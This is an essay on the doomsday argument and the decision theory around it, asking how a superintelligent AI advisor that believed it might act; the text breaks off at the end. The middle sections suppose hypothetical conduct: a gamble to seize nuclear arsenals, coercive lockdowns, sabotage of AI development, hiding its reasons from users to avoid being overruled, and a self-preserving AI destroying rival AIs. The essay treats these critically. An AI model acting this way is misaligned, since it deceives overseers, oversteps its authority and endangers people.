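# How Belief in the Doomsday Argument Could Lead an AI Advisor to Reckless or Paralysed Strategy

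## The doomsday argument and the question it raises about an AI advisor

According to the doomsday argument, the total number of humans who will ever live is probably much smaller than other evidence would suggest. The argument is based on one fact, the place of people now alive in the order of all human births. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it in the early 1980s, the philosopher John Leslie put it into print, and philosophers and physicists have argued about it since.

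The doomsday argument raises a question about artificial intelligence if an AI might believe it. Suppose a superintelligent AI advisor shares its users' aims and recommends or carries out strategy for them. If this advisor accepted the argument, it would think humanity's prospects were far worse than its users believe, for reasons unrelated to any particular war, disease or asteroid. Its recommendations would then depend on exactly what the argument establishes, which is easy to misstate.

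### Numbered balls and birth ranks

We can start with a case that nobody disputes. Two urns look the same from outside. One holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. A fair coin decides which urn you get. You draw one ball at random, and it is number 7.

Number 7 had one chance in ten of turning up from the small urn and one in a million from the large one. The draw therefore favours the small urn by a factor of 100,000. Since the odds started even, the probability that you have the small urn is now 99.999%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tells this story in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), and adds a Mr Simpson, who looks at ball number 7 and still says fifty-fifty. To change Simpson's mind, one can ask what chance he would have given number 7 just before he looked, had he known that the urn held ten balls,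 and what chance had he known that it held a million. If he answers one in ten and one in a million, he has accepted every premise of the calculation.

In the doomsday argument, people take the place of the balls. A person's birth rank is their position in the order of all human births. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates from 2022 data that there have been about 117 billion births so far, so anyone reading this has a rank near that number. That rank is ordinary if humanity ends fairly soon, but very early if trillions of people are still to come.

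To turn this into a calculation one needs a rule for how probable a given birth rank is, and the self-sampling assumption (SSA) supplies it. SSA tells you to reason as if you were a random draw from all the actual observers in your reference class, that is, the set of observers from which you treat yourself as drawn. Take the class to be all humans, past, present and future, and let N be their number. Then the probability of having any particular rank r is

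P(r | N) = 1/N, for every r from 1 to N.

*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) derives the formula from a principle of indifference, which says that if nothing marks my rank as special, I have no reason to give it more or less probability than any other. Leslie made the point less formally in a passage Bostrom quotes, saying that one should think of one's position as "fairly typical rather than highly untypical".

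The doomsday argument does not require believing that people were randomly assigned to the centuries they live in. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, treat the talk of sampling as a convention for using uniform probabilities. They compare it with the game-show puzzle with a prize behind one of three doors, where you can give each door a probability of one third without any theory about how the prize got there.

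The defender of the doomsday argument can also treat a doubter the way one treats Simpson. The defender asks him to set aside his knowledge of when he lives, work out what birth rank he would expect if there were N humans in total, and then update on his actual rank. The order in which he considers his evidence should not change his conclusion. The cases differ, though, because Simpson could have paused before looking at his ball, whereas nobody has ever known all the facts that bear on humanity's survival without knowing his own birth rank. Bostrom tried to describe such a situation, concluded that his attempt did not work, and left the problem unresolved for anyone who does not already find the analogy persuasive.

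### The standard example

Bostrom's version of the argument, which is the standard example, uses two hypotheses. On H1 there will have been 200 billion humans in total, and on H2 there will have been 200 trillion. Before taking your birth rank into account, you assign H1 a probability of 5% and H2 a probability of 95%, based on ordinary evidence about threats such as wars, germs and asteroids. These probabilities reflect a fairly optimistic view of the long run.

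By SSA, your birth rank had a probability of 1 in 200 billion on H1 and 1 in 200 trillion on H2. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, then gives

P(H1 | r) = (0.05 × 1/200 billion) / (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion).

Multiplying the top and bottom by 200 trillion gives 50 / 50.95, or about 98%. H2 falls from 95% to about 2%. The odds of H1 against H2 have gone from 1:19 to 1,000:19. This shift towards small totals is called the doomsday update. The odds change by a factor of a thousand because H2 spreads the same probability over a thousand times as many ranks, so each rank, including yours, gets a thousandth of the share it gets under H1.

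Bostrom put the current birth rank at about 60 billion, roughly half PRB's figure. Such estimates are shaky because no demographic data exist for more than 99% of the time humans have been around, and PRB suspects that its own method undercounts births somewhat. The 98% is the same for any rank r up to 200 billion, because each such rank is a thousand times more probable on H1 than on H2. A rank above 200 billion would refute H1. The estimate does affect how many births H1 leaves for the future, which is about 140 billion on the old figure and 83 billion on the new one.

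The starting probabilities, by contrast, matter a great deal. Someone who began with even odds would end with 1,000 to 1 in favour of H1. Someone who began by giving H1 one chance in a thousand would end at almost fifty-fifty, and someone who began at one in a million would still be 99.9% confident of the 200 trillion. (The last two figures were calculated for this report using the same formula and do not come from the literature.) The update always moves probability towards the smaller total, but it doesn't by itself make that total the more likely one.

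The size of the shift also depends on how one sets up the alternatives. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, a paper that tries to reconstruct the argument from Carter's published work on related questions, objects that the two-hypothesis version is too crude. It asks what fraction x of human-like species end early, after 200 billion people, while the rest go on to 200 trillion, rather than only whether our own species ends early. Across all these species, the share of people who are among the first 200 billion of their kind is 1/(1000 − 999x). An early rank therefore favours theories on which x is high, though not always by the full factor of a thousand.

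If early and late ends start out equally probable overall, treating every value of x as equally plausible raises the probability of an early end from 50% to about 86%. The probability rises to 66% if middling values are more plausible, and to about 95% or 97% if values near 0 and 1 are more plausible. The simple version gives 99.9% from the same start because it in effect treats x as either exactly 0 or exactly 1. So an advisor could accept Carter's reasoning and still be much less pessimistic than the standard example implies. The standard example is useful because anyone can check it, but its 98% is not an estimate of the actual risk.

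### Carter, Leslie, Gott and Nielsen

Carter never published the argument as an argument about doomsday. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to the literature on the far future, identifies its first printed exposition as Leslie's 1989 article in the *Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society*. Leslie had heard rumours of Carter's idea from the physicist Frank Tipler. The astrophysicist Richard Gott independently developed a version and published it in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993). His paper also cites a 1989 paper by the physicist H. B. Nielsen, whom Bostrom credits with another early version, possibly influenced by Tipler.

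Bostrom remarks that most people who hear the argument think at first that something must be wrong with it, and he eventually concludes the same. But he also gives a list of supporters that makes the argument harder to dismiss quickly. Besides Carter, Leslie, Gott, Nielsen and Tipler, it includes the philosophers J. J. C. Smart, Antony Flew, Michael Lockwood and Alan Hájek, the physicists Werner Israel, Stephen Barr and Paul Davies, and the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye. The list relies on Leslie's word, and he was not a neutral source, since he supported the argument himself.

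The doomsday argument's main proponents had heard objections and still held their view. In *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, Kopf, Krtous and Page (1994) argued that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers (the self-indication assumption, or SIA) and that this cancels the doomsday argument's update. They report that Carter, Leslie and Gott all replied at length to a draft and continued to disagree. The fact that able people have accepted the argument doesn't prove it sound, but it makes it less strange to suppose that an able machine might accept it too.

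### Gott's interval and Leslie's shift

Gott's and Leslie's versions are often both called the doomsday argument, but an advisor using one would reason quite differently from an advisor using the other.

In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) describes visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and wondering how long it would last. He assumed that his visit came at no special moment in the Wall's life, so there was a 50% chance that he was there during the middle half of it. If he was, the Wall would last between a third and three times as long again as it already had, or between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit, within that range.

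The same reasoning gives a 95% confidence interval if we use the middle 95% of the lifetime. The future is 39 times as long as the past if 2.5% of the lifetime has passed, and 1/39 as long if 97.5% has passed. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so Gott estimates with 95% confidence that it will last at least another 5,100 years but less than another 7.8 million.

Gott also tested the rule on the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his *Nature* paper came out. By 1997, 36 had closed, all within his limits. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the limits were wide. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had been open for 24 days, so the rule predicted that it would run for another 15 hours or so at least and two and a half years at most, and it ran for another 765 days.

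Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?*, a 2026 article by Jack Murtagh, applies the same method to births instead of years, using a figure of 117 billion births so far. If there is a 50% chance that we are in the middle half of all births, there is a 50% chance that the total will be between 156 billion and 468 billion. At 132 million births a year, the last human would then be born between 295 and 2,659 years from now. For 80% confidence, the range is 98 to 7,977 years. A companion piece, Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years*, gives only an upper limit. With 95% confidence, at most 2.34 trillion people will ever be born, which leaves at most another 17,100 years at 130 million births a year.

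The gap between that ceiling and Gott's 7.8 million years comes mostly from counting births rather than years, and only a little from the slightly different confidence levels. Because the population has grown so much, a random person is far more likely to live late in human history so far than a random year is to fall there. This is why Bostrom holds that anyone who reasons from SSA should count births.

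Bostrom rejects Gott's version whichever clock it uses, mainly because it ignores everything else we know. He gives the example of a member of a gang that has packed a truck with explosives and plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight. Because Stonehenge has stood for nearly four thousand years, Gott's rule would give it a 97.5% chance of standing for another century or so. One could restrict the rule to cases where we have no other information, but then it would not apply to humanity, because we know a lot about the dangers we face.

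The rule also omits a selection effect. If you might have arrived before a thing began or after it ended, finding it in progress is some evidence that it lasts a long time. Caves (2000) independently reached the same two objections in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* and grants Gott's proposal only "a grain of truth".

Leslie's version starts with the probabilities you already have, based on the best evidence you can get, and shifts them. Gott's version is weakest in its use of such evidence. The standard example is an argument of Leslie's type. An advisor with a great deal of empirical knowledge could also adopt this version most easily, since it would not have to ignore anything it knows.

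Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, reviewed nuclear and biological weapons, damage to the ozone layer, runaway warming, accidents in high-energy physics and several other dangers. He first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, then raised it to 40% because of the doomsday argument. He did not use a formula to reach the new figure. The change multiplies the odds by about 13, whereas the standard example multiplies them by a thousand. Three years later, in *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) still thought that humans "may well have a good chance" of surviving the next five centuries.

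### A number of births, with no date and no cause

The doomsday argument is about how many people there will be. It gives a date only with an added assumption about how fast they will be born. This assumption is easy to miss in popular versions of the argument.

In the standard example, H1 leaves about 83 billion future births. At today's 132 million a year, they would run out in about 630 years, but they would last 83,000 years at a million a year and more than 800,000 years at a hundred thousand a year. These figures come from simple division and are not forecasts. Bostrom likewise notes that a small number of future births could be compatible with survival for millions of years if the population fell drastically or people lived much longer.

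In *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, Carter (2004) concludes that a much larger number of future births is unlikely, and describes two ways this could happen. A catastrophe, probably of our own making, may cut our numbers off fairly soon, and the name "doomsday argument" fits only this outcome. Or the population may decline gradually, perhaps under control, which Carter calls the more "optimistic" outcome. This decline would have to start even sooner but could go on for a long time.

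The argument also doesn't single out any particular danger. Two routes to the same total number of humans make your birth rank equally probable, so the update raises the probability of both in the same proportion. Suppose the 5% for H1 consisted of 3% for a nuclear war and 2% for a long, peaceful decline that ends at the same 200 billion. After the update, war stands at about 59% and decline at about 39%. War is still one and a half times as probable as decline, so an advisor deciding whether to worry more about war or falling birth rates would have learnt nothing new about which is more likely.

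### What would the advisor recommend?

Leslie and Gott drew different practical lessons from much the same inference. According to Bostrom, Leslie wanted people to put more effort into reducing the risks, through nuclear disarmament, an early-warning system for meteors, and care with experiments at very high energies. Gott wanted a self-supporting colony on Mars soon, before the money or the ability to get there disappeared, even though he put the chance that we will ever colonise the whole Galaxy at about one in a billion.

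The two academics' advice could at worst have wasted some public money. An AI advisor would have far more influence. Suppose it accepts the standard example in full. Its users think there is a 5% chance that humanity ends after 200 billion people have been born, and the advisor thinks the chance is 98%. It shares its users' goals and understands its instructions. What would it advise them to do?

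The advisor might recommend a drastic, hard-to-reverse gamble with a substantial chance of causing the very catastrophe it is meant to avoid, reasoning that a future that is 98% lost leaves little to lose. It might conclude that the total will be small whatever anyone does, and advise its users not to spend effort on enlarging it. It might read the 98% much as Leslie read his 40%, as a warning that we have underestimated the ordinary dangers and should take greater care with each of them. Or it might give exactly the advice it would have given if it had never heard of Carter's argument, either because it finds a flaw in the argument or because the best action is the same at 98% as at 5%.

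## The view that accepting the argument leads to desperate gambles

Suppose the advisor could seize every nuclear arsenal and dangerous biological laboratory in the world at once. It expects a 30% chance that the attempt would start a war that ends humanity, and a 70% chance that it would remove all the serious dangers and secure the long future of H2. Its users already give that future a 95% chance, so they would think the plan insane. The advisor gives it only a 2% chance without the plan, so it would think the plan greatly improves humanity's prospects.

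### When a gamble beats carrying on

The advisor uses a threshold rule. Suppose a long future has value V and an early end has value zero, however either comes about. If s is humanity's present chance of a long future and p is the gamble's chance of success, carrying on has an expected value of sV and the gamble has an expected value of pV. The gamble is better whenever p is greater than s. Since V multiplies both chances, the advisor doesn't need to know how good the long future would be.

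The plan lowers humanity's chance of survival by 25 percentage points if that chance would otherwise be 95%, but raises it by 68 points if it would otherwise be 2%. In the second case, an advisor following the rule would even choose a plan with a 97% chance of destroying humanity, because a 3% chance of survival is still better than 2%.

The users' 5% is a fairly ordinary starting point. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave a mean probability of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. It also cites an estimate of about one in six by the philosopher Toby Ord. The comparison is rough because these estimates concern a date, while H1 concerns a number of births. Someone who gave H1 a probability of one in six would reach 99.5% after the doomsday update.

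A much smaller initial probability for H1 would be enough. By the same formula, anyone who starts above about 1 in 2,300 should, after the full update, prefer a gamble with a 30% chance of disaster to carrying on. An update of less than a thousandfold can also make the gamble preferable. Leslie's 40% risk of extinction leaves a 60% chance of survival, which is worse than the gamble's 70%.

Reasoning that has nothing to do with birth ranks can also lead to a very high tolerance for risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how much risk people now alive should accept to get superintelligent AI. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years.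 If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everybody at once, building it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%.

The two limits are almost equal, but they have different sources. Bostrom's is high because success would add so many years of life, and it would fall to 33% if success added only 20. He takes the patient's bleak prospects from ordinary mortality figures and deliberately leaves anthropic reasoning out of this paper. The advisor's limit comes entirely from its belief that the patient is dying, and its only evidence for 93 of the 98 percentage points is a birth rank.

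### Two things the threshold rule leaves out

The rule treats all early ends as equally bad, although about 83 billion people would still be born under H1 and none after a failed gamble. This difference hardly matters to an advisor that gives every future life the same weight, since 83 billion is about 0.04% of 200 trillion. Including those lives raises the gamble's required chance of success from 1.86% to 1.91%. But an advisor that cares only about people now alive would have a strong reason not to gamble. At today's birth rate, H1 leaves about 630 more years, so the gamble would risk the lives of everyone alive to prevent something that, with ordinary lifespans, none of them would live to see. The case for gambling therefore depends on giving future people a lot of weight.

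The rule also leaves out the option of gambling later. If preparing would raise the plan's chance of success, the advisor should wait as long as the relative increase in that chance each year is greater than the yearly risk of extinction while it waits.

We can put numbers on this by adding two assumptions to the standard example. Suppose the 98% comes from a constant risk over the next 630 years, which works out at about 0.6% a year, and suppose that preparation cuts the plan's 30% risk of disaster by about a tenth each year. The best time to act is then about 16 years from now, when the risk of disaster has fallen to about 6%. Waiting that long gives an overall chance of success of about 85%, against 70% for acting today. With the users' 5% in place of the 98%, the best wait is about 59 years and the acceptable risk is below 0.1%. (These figures are illustrative arithmetic and come from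 no published estimate.)

So an advisor that accepted the doomsday argument would tolerate a risk about seventy times greater than its users would, but it would have no reason to act in a panic unless the end were much closer than 630 years.

### Why counting AI systems brings the end close

The predicted end comes much sooner if the advisor counts AI systems as observers. At 132 million births a year, the total number of humans ever born would take nearly 900 years to double, while the number of AI systems that have ever existed could double in a year or less.

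Suppose an AI is number r in the series of all AI observers, and that N of them will ever exist. Gott's reasoning treats the fraction r/N as equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. There is then a 50% chance that the AI is in the second half of the series, in which case N is less than 2r. More generally, the chance that the series gets past k further doublings is

P(N > 2^k × r) = 1/2^k.

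The chance of getting past one doubling of the cumulative number is 1/2, and the chance of getting past two is 1/4. So each time the series gets past a doubling, an AI that reasons in this way should expect about a 50% chance that it will end during the next. The AI should also be 95% confident that the final total will be less than 20 times the number so far, which is a little over four doublings. If the number doubles every year, that means the series will end in less than four and a half years.

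Counting humans as well as AIs delays the effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose there have been 117 billion humans and one billion AI observers, and the AI total doubles every year. The combined total then takes about seven years to double, because humans at first far outnumber AIs. After that, AIs make up most of the combined total, and it also doubles about once a year. Brewer and colleagues note that a person can run two overlapping doomsday analyses, one for *Homo sapiens* and one for the whole genus *Homo*. An AI could likewise run one for AIs alone and one for AIs and humans together, and the answers would differ by years. Whether it should count AIs at all is a separate dispute.

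The 50% depends on a prior, the probabilities assigned to N before the AI considers its own place. By SSA, the probability of being number r is 1/N. To get Gott's result from this, the prior for N must also be proportional to 1/N, which gives every doubling the same probability. A total between one and two million is then as likely as one between one and two trillion. Since there is no largest number, these equal shares add up to infinity and cannot be true probabilities. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* reports that Gott defends this prior as right for someone who initially knows nothing about the size of the quantity.

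An AI could start with a proper prior and still be no less pessimistic. Suppose ordinary evidence gives a chance h that the series ends during any particular doubling. The update halves the weight of each further doubling, so the chance of an end within the next one becomes (1 + h)/2, or 50.5% if h is 1%. This follows from the SSA formula, assuming there is room for many more doublings. The AI's high estimate comes almost entirely from the update rather than from what it knows about AI.

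Caves objects to that update in his 2008 follow-up to *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. He argues that the usual Bayesian derivation of Gott's rule ignores the selection effect in finding a thing still in progress. With that effect included, the present age only rules out shorter durations. Getting Gott's numbers then requires a prior on which the chance of lasting beyond a given time halves whenever that time doubles, so the 50% comes from the prior. A defender of SSA can reply that an AI could not have found itself outside the series of AIs, whereas a tourist could have come to Berlin before or after the Wall stood.

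Caves also concludes that one should use Gott's rule only for things with no identifiable time scales. This restriction is harder for the AI to avoid, because the growth of AI depends on chip factories, power stations and money, and people know a fair amount about how quickly each can grow and when it might run short. An advisor with good evidence on these matters should at least begin with it, as Leslie's version requires.

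The prediction that the series will end soon could be correct without a catastrophe. Production might level off, and if it stayed at today's rate, a series that had been doubling yearly would take about 27 years to reach 20 times its present total. *The Doomsday Argument* points out that humans might also become beings in a different reference class, and AIs could make such a change much faster.

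### What a frightened advisor might do

An advisor that expected the end within a doubling or two would have little time to prepare. It would also have little idea where to look, because the doomsday argument doesn't identify a particular danger. It might search obsessively for hidden pathogens or build giant telescope arrays to watch for threats from space. It might suspect other AI systems, or even itself, of having hostile aims. It could order lockdowns before any outbreak and restrict people's freedom to keep them safe.

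If the advisor counts AIs and humans together, rapid growth in the number of AIs makes the end seem near, so it might also try to stop AI development permanently. It could argue for this openly, but it could also spread propaganda or sabotage the work.

The advisor would have a motive to hide its reasons. Most people do not count AIs when they think about humanity's future, so they would probably treat its forecast as a malfunction and overrule it. If it believed that being overruled would cost humanity its last chance, it might work in secret and give its users other reasons for its recommendations. It might think this was kinder than causing a panic. A test for bad aims might miss the problem, because the advisor's aims would be good.

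These scenarios are conjectures about how such a system might reason, and some depend on the doomsday argument more than others. The excessive precautions follow fairly directly from a belief that extinction is both likely and near. Concealment also requires an advisor that will deceive its users whenever it thinks the stakes are high enough. Such an advisor would be dangerous whatever convinced it that the stakes were high. Concealment would also remove the best safeguard against a mistaken 98%, the chance that somebody else would check the calculation and find the error.

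### Is there a limited total of observers to use up?

A misaligned AI, one that does not share its users' aims, could draw a harsher conclusion. If the total number of observers is fixed, each new one seems to use up a place. An AI that wanted to survive might then see other AIs as competitors for the remaining places. It could try to destroy them, attack the people who build them, or quietly campaign against AI development. If it succeeded, it might hope to live on alone for millions of years without adding to the total. Even an AI that did not value survival for its own sake, such as one built to maximise energy production, would want to prevent an end that stopped it pursuing its goal.

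This plan has a flaw even if the total really is limited. An AI that already exists has already taken its place in the series, and destroying it does not free the place. Only preventing new AIs would help. (The flaw disappears if the AI counts moments of experience instead of observers, since a shorter life contains fewer moments.)

Spreading H1's remaining 83 billion births over 83,000 years instead of 630 would give humanity a longer history, but the same number of people would live. A well-meaning advisor that values each life equally therefore has no reason to prefer the slower version.

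It is also a mistake to treat the predicted total number of humans as a limit that causes extinction when it is reached. Suppose that there will be 200 billion humans because an asteroid will hit the Earth in 630 years. Halving the birth rate today would reduce the total to about 158 billion, but it would not delay the asteroid.

Creating fewer observers could delay a catastrophe if the observers themselves might cause it. For example, if every new AI system had some chance of causing one, building fewer systems each year would reduce the yearly risk. But this is an ordinary reason for caution about AI, and it doesn't depend on the doomsday argument.

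A story in Bostrom's *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* shows how tempting the mistake can be. Adam and Eve are the only people who have ever lived, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve form the firm intention to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The chance of that is ordinarily one in ten thousand. But if no deer comes, Adam will have been one of the first two people out of billions, which SSA makes extremely improbable. With two billion people in all, the calculation gives a probability of about 99.999% that the deer will come, so Adam can wait for dinner instead of hunting.

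Bostrom denies that Adam has gained power over deer, although it looks as if he has. He argues that Adam's intention is, for Adam, a sign that the deer will come but doesn't cause them to, just as a falling barometer is a good sign of rain but doesn't cause it. Bostrom thinks that if Adam had really tried the scheme, almost certainly no deer would have appeared. Adam would have been wrong even though he had reasoned correctly from SSA and his evidence.

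Bostrom also imagines someone who knows every objective fact Adam knows but is outside his reference class. That person should still give the deer one chance in ten thousand. Similarly, if an AI counts only AIs as observers, its human users are outside its reference class. Even if they accept SSA and agree with the AI on all the facts about AI, they have no reason to share its forecast of a 50% chance of the end in each doubling.

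In a version closer to real politics, Bostrom describes an all-powerful and permanent world government, UN++, that faces a series of possible dangerous gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of occurring. It resolves to found, for each burst that occurs, enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by some large factor. With a factor of a thousand and a single burst, the doomsday update reduces the probability of the burst from 90% to less than 1%, even though the bursts come from distant events that no policy on Earth can affect.

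Whether the government should adopt the plan depends on how it ought to make decisions. Under evidential decision theory, it should choose the action that would be the best news. Adopting the plan is news that the burst probably won't happen, so Bostrom concludes that, under theories of this kind, the government should adopt it if the burst were bad enough. Under causal decision theory, the government should judge the plan by its effects, and so reject it if it has no influence on the burst.

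UN++ threatens to create observers to make a disaster improbable, while the misaligned AI does the reverse, preventing observers from existing to make its own long survival probable. If the AI follows causal decision theory, it has no reason to do this unless the other AIs are dangerous to it in some ordinary way. If it follows evidential decision theory, it has some reason, because its early place among observers would be easier to reconcile with a long future if few new observers were created each year. But it would then be acting to get good news about a danger that its action does nothing to remove.

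### An estimate of about 0.1%

One informal estimate of the likelihood of such a catastrophe comes from multiplying eight guessed probabilities about an AI that wants to preserve itself. Each guess assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Guess | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level general AI arrives within 50 years | 80% | 80% |
| The doomsday argument with SSA is valid for AIs | 10% | 8% |
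| Counting AI observers is the right way to apply it | 50% | 4% |
| The AI accepts the valid argument | 75% | 3% |
| The argument predicts an end in the near term | 90% | 2.7% |
| The AI has a significant drive to preserve itself | 40% | 1.08% |
| The AI decides to act | 50% | 0.54% |
| Nobody stops it, and a catastrophe follows | 20% | 0.11% |

The multiplication is correct, but the answer is no more reliable than the guesses. Halving every guess would reduce the product to about 0.0004%, while doubling every guess, with a ceiling of 100%, would raise it to 6.4%. These results differ by a factor of about 15,000, and few people could confidently say that guesses like these are accurate to within a factor of two.

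The second step also wrongly requires the argument to be valid, since an AI can act on an invalid argument just as readily. Suppose the AI would accept the argument 75% of the time if it were valid and 10% of the time if it were not. The overall chance of acceptance is then 16.5% instead of 7.5%, and if the other guesses stay the same, the final figure rises to about 0.24%.

The calculation can show that the risk may not be negligible even if the doomsday argument is probably wrong and most AIs would probably do nothing drastic about it. It also helps people find where they disagree. It is very little help in judging the advisor, which shares its users' aims and would not be acting to save itself. The last three steps of the estimate would need different guesses for the advisor, and nobody has a record of such advisors on which to base them.

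### A probability of doom that stays fixed

In the case for gambling, the advisor compares a 70% chance of success with a 2% chance of survival otherwise. This assumes that nothing else the advisor does can change the 2%. A new vaccine or arms treaty doesn't change anyone's birth rank, so if the advisor treats the 98% chance of extinction as a settled fact, its precautions will never seem to make humanity safer. In trying to protect humanity, it may take stronger precautions, then turn to a reckless gamble when these don't seem to help either.

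But the advisor does not apply the 98% to the gamble. It bases the gamble's 30% chance of disaster on ordinary evidence about weapons and war, like the users' 5%, and has not updated it on birth rank. If the gamble succeeded, it would lead to 200 trillion people, and anyone alive today would be just as surprisingly early as under H2. The case for gambling therefore assumes that the probability of doom is fixed under every ordinary policy and that only a gamble can escape it. The case fails if the advisor must recalculate that probability for each action, including the gamble.

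## Whether the doomsday estimate changes with the action chosen

If an early birth rank is evidence that humanity will end soon, it is evidence of that whatever humanity does next. The advisor should therefore apply the doomsday update to its estimate of extinction risk under the gamble as well as under carrying on.

### Updating both options

Let p be the probability, on ordinary evidence, that an action leads to a long future. Let M be the total number of humans if it does, and m the total if it doesn't. By SSA, the present birth rank had a probability of 1/M in the first case and 1/m in the second, so Bayes' theorem gives

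P(long future | birth rank, action) = p / (p + (1 − p) × M/m).

For carrying on, p is 0.95 and M/m is 1,000, which gives a 1.9% chance of a long future. The gamble replaces the present 5% risk with a 30% risk. If success leads to the same 200 trillion people, and we count failure as an end at 200 billion, the gamble's chance of a long future is 0.7/300.7, or 0.23%. Under the doomsday argument, carrying on is eight times as likely as the gamble to lead to a long future, compared with 1.36 times on ordinary evidence.

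Even this flatters the gamble, because a failed attempt would end humanity now, at about 117 billion births. With that figure, the gamble's chance drops to 0.14% and carrying on leads by 14 to 1. (These numbers, and the others below that have no named source, extend the standard example by simple arithmetic and do not come from the literature.)

The update leaves the safer option ahead, as it always will when two plans have the same M and m, because the formula gives a higher result to the plan with the higher p. An advisor that accepts the doomsday argument and applies it to every option will therefore rank such plans by their chance of a long future in the same order as its users do.

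An advisor that follows evidential decision theory must calculate in this way, because the probabilities it uses are conditional on the action and on all the evidence, including the birth rank. It would therefore reject the gamble.

It may seem absurd that a plan with a 70% chance of success on ordinary evidence should have a 99.8% chance of failure. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, gives a simpler case with the same structure. A gambler about to throw fair dice plans to spend any winnings on something that would greatly increase the number of future people, such as space colonies. By SSA, she should think her chance of winning is lower than the odds on the dice. Olum regards this as a reason to reject the reasoning behind the doomsday argument. Whether or not he is right, an advisor can't consistently find the gambler's pessimism absurd and trust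 its own 98%, since both come from the same step.

### A larger prize doesn't help

Suppose the advisor's users value every life equally, and a successful gamble would lead to 400 trillion people instead of 200 trillion. On ordinary evidence, the gamble now gives an average of about 280 trillion lives, compared with about 190 trillion for carrying on, so the users might accept a 30% risk of extinction. The evidential advisor would still reject the gamble, because doubling the number of people doubles M/m and so roughly halves the chance of reaching that number.

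We can see how far this goes by working out the expected total number of births after the update. If an action leads to totals N₁, N₂ and so on with ordinary probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the update gives each total a weight of pᵢ/Nᵢ. The expected total then comes to

E(N | birth rank, action) = 1 / (p₁/N₁ + p₂/N₂ + …).

This is a harmonic mean, a kind of average that depends mainly on the smallest values. It is about 3.9 trillion for carrying on and about 0.67 trillion for the gamble, whether the prize is 200 trillion people, 400 trillion or infinitely many. If the present risk of humanity ending at 200 billion people is 5%, an evidential advisor that wants as many lives as possible would refuse any plan that raises that risk above about 5.1%, however large the prize. Accepting the doomsday argument has made the advisor more cautious about such gambles than its users are.

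Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, notes that an evidential decision theorist who uses SSA generally makes the same choices as a causal decision theorist who uses SIA. In the original gamble, both advisors would carry on, since SIA cancels the doomsday update and restores the users' 95% and 70%. But they would disagree about the 400 trillion. In Armstrong's puzzles, the reference class consists of identical copies who all face the same choice, whereas here it contains every human who ever lives and only the advisor is choosing.

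### Why a causal advisor keeps changing its mind

Causal decision theory judges each option by what it would cause, holding fixed the advisor's beliefs about anything the choice can't affect. Suppose there is already a fact about whether carrying on would end in disaster, and another about whether the gamble would. The advisor can't change either fact, but its choice determines which one affects the outcome. Its birth-rank evidence bears only on the option it will actually take, because only that option determines how many people there will be.

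An advisor that is sure it will carry on should conclude from the early birth rank that carrying on will almost certainly end in disaster. It learns nothing from the rank about how the gamble would have turned out. It therefore gives carrying on a 1.9% chance of success and the gamble a 70% chance, the same numbers as in the case for gambling, so it should gamble.

But an advisor that is sure it will gamble should conclude that the gamble will almost certainly fail, and it learns nothing about how carrying on would have turned out. It gives the gamble a 0.23% chance of success and carrying on a 95% chance, so it should carry on. The advisor then has a reason to switch from whichever option it settles on.

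There is one degree of confidence at which it would be indifferent. If q is the probability the advisor gives to gambling, the two options have these chances of a long future:

carrying on: (1 − q) × 1.9% + q × 95%

gambling: (1 − q) × 70% + q × 0.23%

They are equal when q is about 42%, and each option then has a 41% chance. This value of q corresponds to a probability of gambling of only about 11% before the advisor takes the birth rank into account. The probability rises because the birth rank is also evidence about what the advisor will do. Gambling makes an early end more likely, and an early end makes an early rank more likely, so the rank multiplies the odds that the advisor will gamble by about 5.9.

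The advisor might keep revising its confidence until it reached 42%. It would then have no reason to prefer either option, although on ordinary evidence one carries a 5% risk and the other 30%. Binding itself to carrying on wouldn't help, because it would then be sure it was going to carry on, and would think it had given up a 70% chance for a 1.9% one.

This is a particular problem for an advisor that its users built to be careful. If it knows it is careful, it expects to carry on, and that expectation makes the gamble look far better. Its users would be relying on its cautious habits to keep it from acting on its own calculations.

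Bostrom describes a similar trap in a puzzle he calls Meta-Newcomb. You may take only box B, or both box B and box A, which holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if you take only that box, and nothing if you take both. Sometimes he acts before you choose, based on his prediction, and sometimes he waits to see what you choose. An equally reliable second predictor then tells you that either you will take both boxes and the first predictor has not acted yet, or you will take only B and he has already acted.

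A causal decision theorist who expects to take both boxes should take only B, because the choice will determine what goes into B. But one who expects to take only B should take both, because B's contents are already fixed. The causal decision theorist therefore can't settle on a choice, while an evidential decision theorist takes only B and very likely gets a million dollars. The puzzle doesn't involve birth ranks, which suggests that the advisor's instability comes at least partly from causal decision theory rather than the doomsday argument.

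### If the risks are a matter of chance

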